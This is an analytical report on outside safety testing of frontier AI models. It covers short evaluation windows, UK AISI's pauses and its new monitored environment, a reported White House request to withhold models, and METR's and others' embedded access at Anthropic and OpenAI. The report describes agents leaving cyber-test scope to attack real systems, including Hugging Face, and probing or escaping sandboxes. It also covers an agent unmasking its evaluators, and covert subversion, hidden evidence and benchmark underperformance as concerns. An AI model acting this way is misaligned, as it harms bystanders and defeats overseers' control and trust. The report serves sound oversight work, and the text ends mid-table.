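The time allowed for testing has not grown in step with the depth of access. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes developers' and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The two-week figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes directly from METR.

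| Model | Evaluator | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
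| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

All of these are shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. They may not be typical, because many developers and evaluators don't publish dates.

### What a short window removes

METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but at most one week for nearly all of the results it published, because it collected them after learning of a possible bug. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on the 11th that the second was final. On the 12th, it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally run the tests again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th and published on the 19th.

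METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison between its own harness and Codex. It read the reasoning from only a small sample of runs, and said it hoped to cover all its main tests in future evaluations. The endpoint with visible reasoning did not offer zero data retention, which may be why the 81 transcripts came from other sets of tasks and not from HCAST, the largest part of METR's time-horizon suite.

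Evaluators often have to give up new experiments first. Apollo Research received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

Long agent tests also become impractical. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. A three-day window would fit only one such run. The faster GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Twelve such runs would take nearly eight days one after another. An evaluator can run them at the same time if rate limits allow it, but then a fault in the set-up affects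 every run. Zero Energy had a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended.

Token limits save time, but in an earlier UK AISI study of simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. At a constant speed, a run that used all 100 million tokens would take ten times as long as one that used 10 million.

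### OpenAI's guidance and the evaluators' complaints

OpenAI agrees with evaluators about much of this in its May 2026 guidance. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and says a score still rising with more tokens is only a lower bound. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring maximum capability, comparing models or testing safeguards, and to choose the harness accordingly. It also asks them to report refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test. METR's three scores for Sol, published a month later, are a good example of the openness about cheating that OpenAI recommends.

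OpenAI wants evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, and reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber tests when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long conversation. But in METR's preliminary tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. Both findings may be right, because the models and tasks differ. Codex is a sensible baseline, but evaluators need time to try other harnesses before they can claim to have measured a model's best performance.

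The guidance sets no minimum for how long evaluators should have with a model, although it says they should report how long the model had to complete its tasks. OpenAI commits to sharing advice on elicitation and, where evaluators need them, reasoning traces. These save some work, but they would not have enabled Apollo to develop new experiments for Opus 4.6 in a few days.

Evaluators also depend on statements from the developer that they can't check. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR assumed this was true and said it had not verified it. OpenAI's guidance covers how evaluators should check their own results but gives them no way to check the developer's statements.

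## UK AISI in 2026: tests paused and models withheld

An evaluator who tests a closed model on the developer's servers can lose access to it at short notice. UK AISI had deeper access than most outsiders, including to models with their cyber classifiers switched off, but in late July 2026 it suspended its riskiest cyber tests because its own testing environment wasn't secure enough. In September it had no access to at least one leading American model, and the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold others.

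### The summer pauses

In July 2026, several developers and evaluators discovered that AI agents had gone outside their cyber tests and acted on real people and computer systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the related tests on 28 July and disabled its own staff's access to its most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had improved its security.

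Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly halted its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company blamed the three hacking incidents on an outside evaluator's faulty set-up. Because Anthropic controlled the models, even an evaluator with a secure set-up would presumably have had to wait.

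Anthropic announced on 31 August that external testing had resumed. It had built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it also runs during outsiders' tests, it could affect what they measure. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) needs the model to try, but the classifier would end the attempt.

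On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks". The review would cover how OpenAI agrees the scope of a test, assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping a run. The announcement contained no new terms, but it showed that a developer can set conditions on the evaluator's environment as well as on the model.

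A fault at one evaluator can affect several developers at once. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for OpenAI and others, found that its customers' incidents came from the same problem in one test scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out whether their tests used a configuration later found to be faulty. Such a fault can affect results as well as security, because a model that was supposed to be offline may have found help on the internet, making its score too high.

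### UK AISI's new environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes, which the institute made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

UK AISI tightened control of internet access. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, but it had let agents in its cyber ranges use the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In August, it had promised that staff would have to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default.

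UK AISI also introduced live monitoring, which is meant to watch a test as it runs and flag or block actions outside the test's scope. In the July incident, its general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th, three days after the agents' unauthorised activity began.

The third change was to the tests. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear to the agent that the task could be solved only by going beyond the permitted scope. The instructions also lacked rules on how agents could use the internet. UK AISI committed to checking that each task can be solved by the intended route, and to designing tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions.

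The cyber security commentator Ciaran Martin thinks these controls were right but late. UK AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Martin argues that tightening the controls then would have prevented the incident in UK AISI's test. UK AISI largely concedes this. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

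The word "most" excludes some evaluations. As of 25 November, AISI had not announced on its blog that cyber tests with open internet access had restarted. The Zero Energy range results it published in December suggest that it was at least running demanding tests on simulated networks again.

### What an offline test can't measure

UK AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed. If the agents had been offline, it would have found no attacks on outsiders, even from agents that would carry them out if connected to the internet. An offline test may also underestimate an agent's ability, because the agent may fail without a tool that a real attacker would quickly download.

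Evaluators have several options between an isolated network and the open internet:

| Set-up | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, with tools supplied in advance | Skill in attacking the simulated targets | The evaluator has to guess which tools the agent will want |
| Simulated internet, with invented sites and people | Whether the agent attacks bystanders | The agent may recognise the simulation |
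| Live internet, limited to approved sites and actions | Use of real tools and documentation | The agent may misuse something on the approved list |
| Open internet | Most of what a human attacker could do online | The agent may harm real people |

Even an isolated network is safe only if the isolation works. In one of Irregular's tests, the evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A model that has been told it is offline may treat a real website as part of the exercise.

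A list of approved sites also has limits. GitHub, for example, hosts many of the tools an agent might need, but it lets users propose changes to other people's software. The evaluator would have to allow downloads and block posting.

UK AISI used a simulation to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack other people's software, which would be too dangerous to test on the live internet. Simulations are hard to make convincing. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Using the live internet doesn't fully solve this problem either, since UK AISI could not be sure when the agents in July believed their actions were real.

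An isolated range is probably good enough for measuring technical skill if the evaluator supplies plenty of tools. But to test whether an agent will deceive or attack outsiders, UK AISI now has to choose between a simulation that the agent may recognize as one and a live test that the institute may not be able to justify.

### The White House request

Politico reported the second interruption on 24 September. It said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico had two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official told Politico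 that the government wanted to secure American systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". No one has publicly linked the request to the security of UK AISI's tests.

An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The evidence for the request therefore comes from three unnamed people, two of them officials of the governments involved. That is fairly good evidence, but nobody has published the request or its exact terms.

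The evidence about individual models varies:

| Model | Whether UK AISI received it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Yes | Press report; UK AISI published its findings |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | No | Letter from UK AISI's director to a parliamentary committee |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes, before release | The same letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly not before release | Press reports that rely on unnamed sources |
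| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, by 12 October | Public statement by the UK's AI minister |

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos. Anthropic explained that only "a set of U.S. organizations" had access to the later model, Mythos 5.1. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's story, adds that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. This is consistent with the reported request but doesn't prove that the request was the reason access was limited.

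The evidence linking the request to the three models released on 22 September is weaker. Kelly (2026) made this link in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, but neither company confirmed it when asked.

The reported request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently bar UK AISI from any model, but a short delay could have used up all the time available before a release. UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. If US agencies had used those days for their own review, UK AISI would have received the model on release day unless Anthropic postponed the launch.

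After a public release, UK AISI could still have tested Opus 5.5 through the ordinary API. But the classifiers would have interfered with its tests, and it could not have reported a problem before customers had the model. It couldn't test Mythos 5.1 even that way, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain.

The same US office had reportedly restricted CAISI, the US evaluator, a few months earlier. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out an executive order. This article also relied on unnamed sources. CAISI had resumed publishing by July, when it released reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

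The dispute over British access seems to have been short. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, The Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show whether UK AISI had received the withheld models. Better evidence came in December, when OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. There is no similar public confirmation for Mythos 5.1.

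Narayan still warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

### No power to compel access

UK AISI tests closed models under voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it this power would require legislation. The European Commission, by contrast, has powers over developers that supply models in the EU.

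Parliament could require developers to give UK AISI access for a minimum period before they sell a model in Britain. A developer could then no longer refuse just because it preferred to, and UK AISI could plan its tests around that period. But Britain has no major AI developer, so the law's main sanction would be to keep foreign companies out of the British market. The law would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. If the US government asked a company to withhold a model, the company might leave Britain out of the launch.

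A legal duty might also produce shallower access than voluntary cooperation does. UK AISI needs developers to switch off classifiers, explain how their safeguards work and fix faulty endpoints, and a company that cooperates only because it must could do these things slowly. Developers currently benefit from cooperating because UK AISI shares its findings so that they can repair weaknesses. For example, its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This arrangement lasts only while developers are free to cooperate, and the White House request put that freedom in doubt.

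Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making UK AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it support British AI evaluation companies, with Inspect, its open-source testing software, as a common standard. UK AISI could help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify companies that meet them. They also want UK AISI to do more research on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions.

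They acknowledge that supporting the industry would take UK AISI beyond its present role as a research body, which would need a political decision, and could overstretch its technical staff. A more basic objection is that the government could not learn from this work what an unreleased American model can do. The proposals would therefore not replace access to models, though they would give UK AISI useful work if it lost that access again.

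### Models it can test without asking

UK AISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model after its release. Neither the developers nor a government could have withdrawn AISI's copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI can also run tests that change the weights. On 26 October it published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The study found that the filtering worked but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

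Tests of open models can only partly replace access to closed ones. If UK AISI could test only open models, it would learn what attackers can download today, but it would see each new level of cyber ability months after the developers of closed models had reached it.

UK AISI runs GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so it is also solely responsible for containing the model. Anthropic can suspend tests of an unreleased Claude model, and its new classifier may stop a run that the evaluator's monitoring has missed. GLM-5.2's developer can't suspend UK AISI's tests or stop a run.

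## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator with a special endpoint can test whatever model the developer puts behind it, but only in situations the evaluator has thought to create. The evaluator can't use the endpoint to see how the model behaved during training, or what it does when the developer's own staff give it access to internal code and computers. Testing one model through an endpoint also doesn't show how capable the company's newer, unreleased models are.

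These gaps matter because a model can be dangerous before its release, as METR argued in January 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests, so most of the evidence was in OpenAI's records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site to investigate, and that two more visits brought the total to six days. They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

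METR had already worked with broader inside access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought. The assessment covered one month.

### METR's proposal

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a fuller assessment to establish the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause. OpenAI describes the proposal as a broad survey of misalignment, or behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. According to thezvi, METR wanted to analyse incidents inside the company and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

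Such a survey, like the incident reports METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol, can include only what the developer's monitoring caught. Eight days before the proposal, METR had warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their actions. An evaluator can find out whether a developer's records understate the risk only by running experiments that could bring out unrecorded behaviour.

METR proposes that independent experimenters ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones notes that this includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. With these, an evaluator could recreate the conditions of an incident and change one thing at a time. Checkpoints from training would help find the cause. If a model hides its mistakes in 1% of runs at one checkpoint and 8% at the next, something in the training between them probably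 encouraged this behavior.

Experiments on rare behaviour also need a lot of computing power. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, an evaluator needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, that is about three million runs. At 20,000 tokens each, they would use 60 billion tokens, which would take about six weeks at a million tokens a minute or ten hours at 100 million. Behaviour this rare still matters to a developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks, because it would occur in ordinary use. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by searching for situations that make the behaviour more likely.

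In its proposal, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

### The terms at each company

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire makes tools for reading the models' internal workings.

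| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Use models' internals to monitor and debug training |
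| Team and duration | Six people; duration not given | Six people; four months | Not given | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not given |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, alignment tests, their results and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
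| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Not given | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Not given |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material | Not given | No public results on internal-only models | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

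METR's role at Anthropic is the broadest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic wants its staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter if, for example, a new one let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because evaluators rely on written reasoning to detect deception.

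Other evaluators get less from Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers. According to Reuters, first-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has less freedom to publish than Apollo has at OpenAI, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more.

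OpenAI instead assigns each evaluator a separate task. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A public endpoint would be of little use for testing the claims about training and internal use.

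Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests, because a model can pass them all and still be unsafe if they omit an important kind of misbehaviour. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning about a training run, Apollo could look for the warning in the company's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers might never learn about the warning. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing an employee's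 mistake as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over criticism that rests only on what staff remember.

### Whether inside access changed a conclusion

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the best available test of what this kind of access adds. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded arrangement, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

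Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used to train models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

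acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

In one year, Anthropic's models improved an estimated 1.9 times as much as they would have at the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was less certain, and it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Outsiders could have estimated this figure closely without access to the internal data. The estimates below come from thezvi and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and may not all measure the same thing.

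| Source | Estimated rate of progress compared with the past |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's expectation for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's November report | 1.9 times |

METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding them raised the estimate by only 0.2, and the card's figure is well inside METR's confidence interval.

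The unreleased models were more useful for explaining the change in pace. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single leap and that progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. Suppose an index that normally rises by 10 points a year rises by 10 in six months. That could be five points of ordinary progress plus a five-point leap, or a new rate of 20 points a year. Over the next six months, the index would rise by five points in the first case and 10 in the second. Anthropic's later models provide data for that extra period, and their scores fit a lasting change of pace better. However, there are only a few of these models, and they all come from one company.

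METR also used inside information to rule out the most obvious cause of Anthropic's faster progress. It was confident that the speedup did not come from scaling training compute faster. An outsider who sees only the models' scores would find this hard to establish.

A simple model shows why it matters. If scores rise in proportion to the growth of compute, *c*, plus the growth of efficiency, *e*, then

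rate of progress = *k*(*c* + *e*)

where *k* is a constant. Suppose *c* and *e* were both 1 at first, for a total of 2. If the total becomes 3.8, which is 1.9 times as high, and *c* stays at 1, then *e* must have risen to 2.8. In this example, efficiency is improving 2.8 times as fast as before.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times that rate. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted human researchers, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

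Inside access also produced some weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a separate survey listed in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR was sceptical of the size of those estimates too.

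METR developed some of its concerns by reading Anthropic's published arguments. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that the company's staff survey sampled too few people to support its conclusion. METR's own study estimated the speedup that Anthropic's argument had left out.

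Some published figures suggested a larger effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if his estimate is right, overall progress may have sped up by less, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

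Researchers with no inside access had found an earlier acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. METR's baseline includes the period when developers first released such models, so METR probably found a further acceleration beyond the one Epoch AI described.

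### What the benchmarks leave out

Data from inside AI companies can also make progress look slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted.

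Both findings may be right, since METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and warned that its index might exaggerate real improvement. It also said progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Someone with access to both companies could apply the same measure of real research work to each and find out whether Anthropic is ahead or just measures its progress differently.

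METR was least certain about the future. It saw no major shortage of compute, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these possible obstacles several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This is good evidence that deeper access affected METR's judgement, and a reason to think more information could change it again.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

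METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could say how much access it had, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

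METR told readers they would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Readers can examine the published index and its confidence interval, but they have little way to check the conclusions about future obstacles. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, so another expert might have read it differently.

thezvi suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public version. This is plausible, because Anthropic said it removed details that could help other developers move faster, and the most effective techniques are the ones it would most want to hide. But METR did not say that all the missing evidence pointed in one direction, so readers shouldn't add an allowance of their own to the 1.9.

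McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap". The concern about a roadmap is serious because publishing the causes of the acceleration could increase the risk METR was studying, but it doesn't justify hiding the evidence from everyone. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the evidence without making it public.

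The redactions were much heavier than in METR's pilot with four developers earlier in the year. METR said at the time that no company had withheld additional information important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The subject may explain the difference, because a study of what makes research faster is bound to contain more trade secrets than one about misaligned agents.

The October agreement gives Anthropic narrower grounds for redaction, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. If Anthropic keeps strictly to these, it could not remove a figure for training efficiency just because the figure would help a competitor. If it did, METR could publicly contest the redaction without revealing the figure.

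### Criticism of the arrangements

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company. Bank regulators have large teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas he expects METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

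Krell's objection applies most strongly to any claim that METR has audited the whole company. Six people can still investigate a few questions thoroughly, particularly if they choose the questions themselves. METR may also be able to add staff, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

A more basic problem is that developers choose their evaluators, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may avoid offending the company. METR removes one source of pressure by refusing payment, but it still needs access to do its work. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI often approves each member of the investigating team and chooses which staff they can interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

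Developers have reason to be careful about whom they let in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information. Background checks and secure laptops would address this risk. Having the developer choose which employees an evaluator can interview does much less for security and can keep the evaluator from people who know about a problem.

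Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, similarly says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She criticises OpenAI for giving none of the four groups access to its internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to contact someone other than Apollo.

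In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI did not mention that pledge in its announcement. It presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

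OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This answers the charge that the access is superficial, but employees still have more, since they can search old conversations and ask a colleague in another team what went wrong.

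thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for instance, could confirm all four of its claims without finding out whether OpenAI had released a model against the advice of its safety staff. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the terms, still considers the projects reasonable as a first step if broader ones follow.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, reportedly for improperly sharing information while working with an outside group. They may have personal reasons to criticise the company, but they also know how its staff deal with outside investigators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, current employees may now be more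 cautious about what they tell Apollo, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

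## The EU Code of Practice and technical means of secure access

Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators inside access under agreements they had negotiated themselves. In the European Union, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models also have legal duties. The AI Act requires them to evaluate these models and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms serious enough to significantly affect the EU market as a whole. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta are not listed. Companies that haven't signed must show compliance in some other way.

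### When signatories need outside evaluators

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (European Commission, 2025), the Code's safety chapter, contains the rules on outside testing. Signatories must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the signatory's staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

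The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, or know of any change in its design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous.

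A model that used this exception hasn't had the full assessment, so it presumably can't serve as the reference for the next model. This should stop a developer from reaching a much more capable model through a series of small, exempt steps. But the developer can run the benchmarks itself, and a model that underperforms on them would look safer than it is.

The second exception applies if a signatory searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable security. After the containment failures of July 2026, a developer could plausibly turn down some experienced evaluators on security grounds.

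### What counts as adequate access

The Code has separate rules for the full risk assessment and for monitoring after release:

| | Full risk assessment | Monitoring after release |
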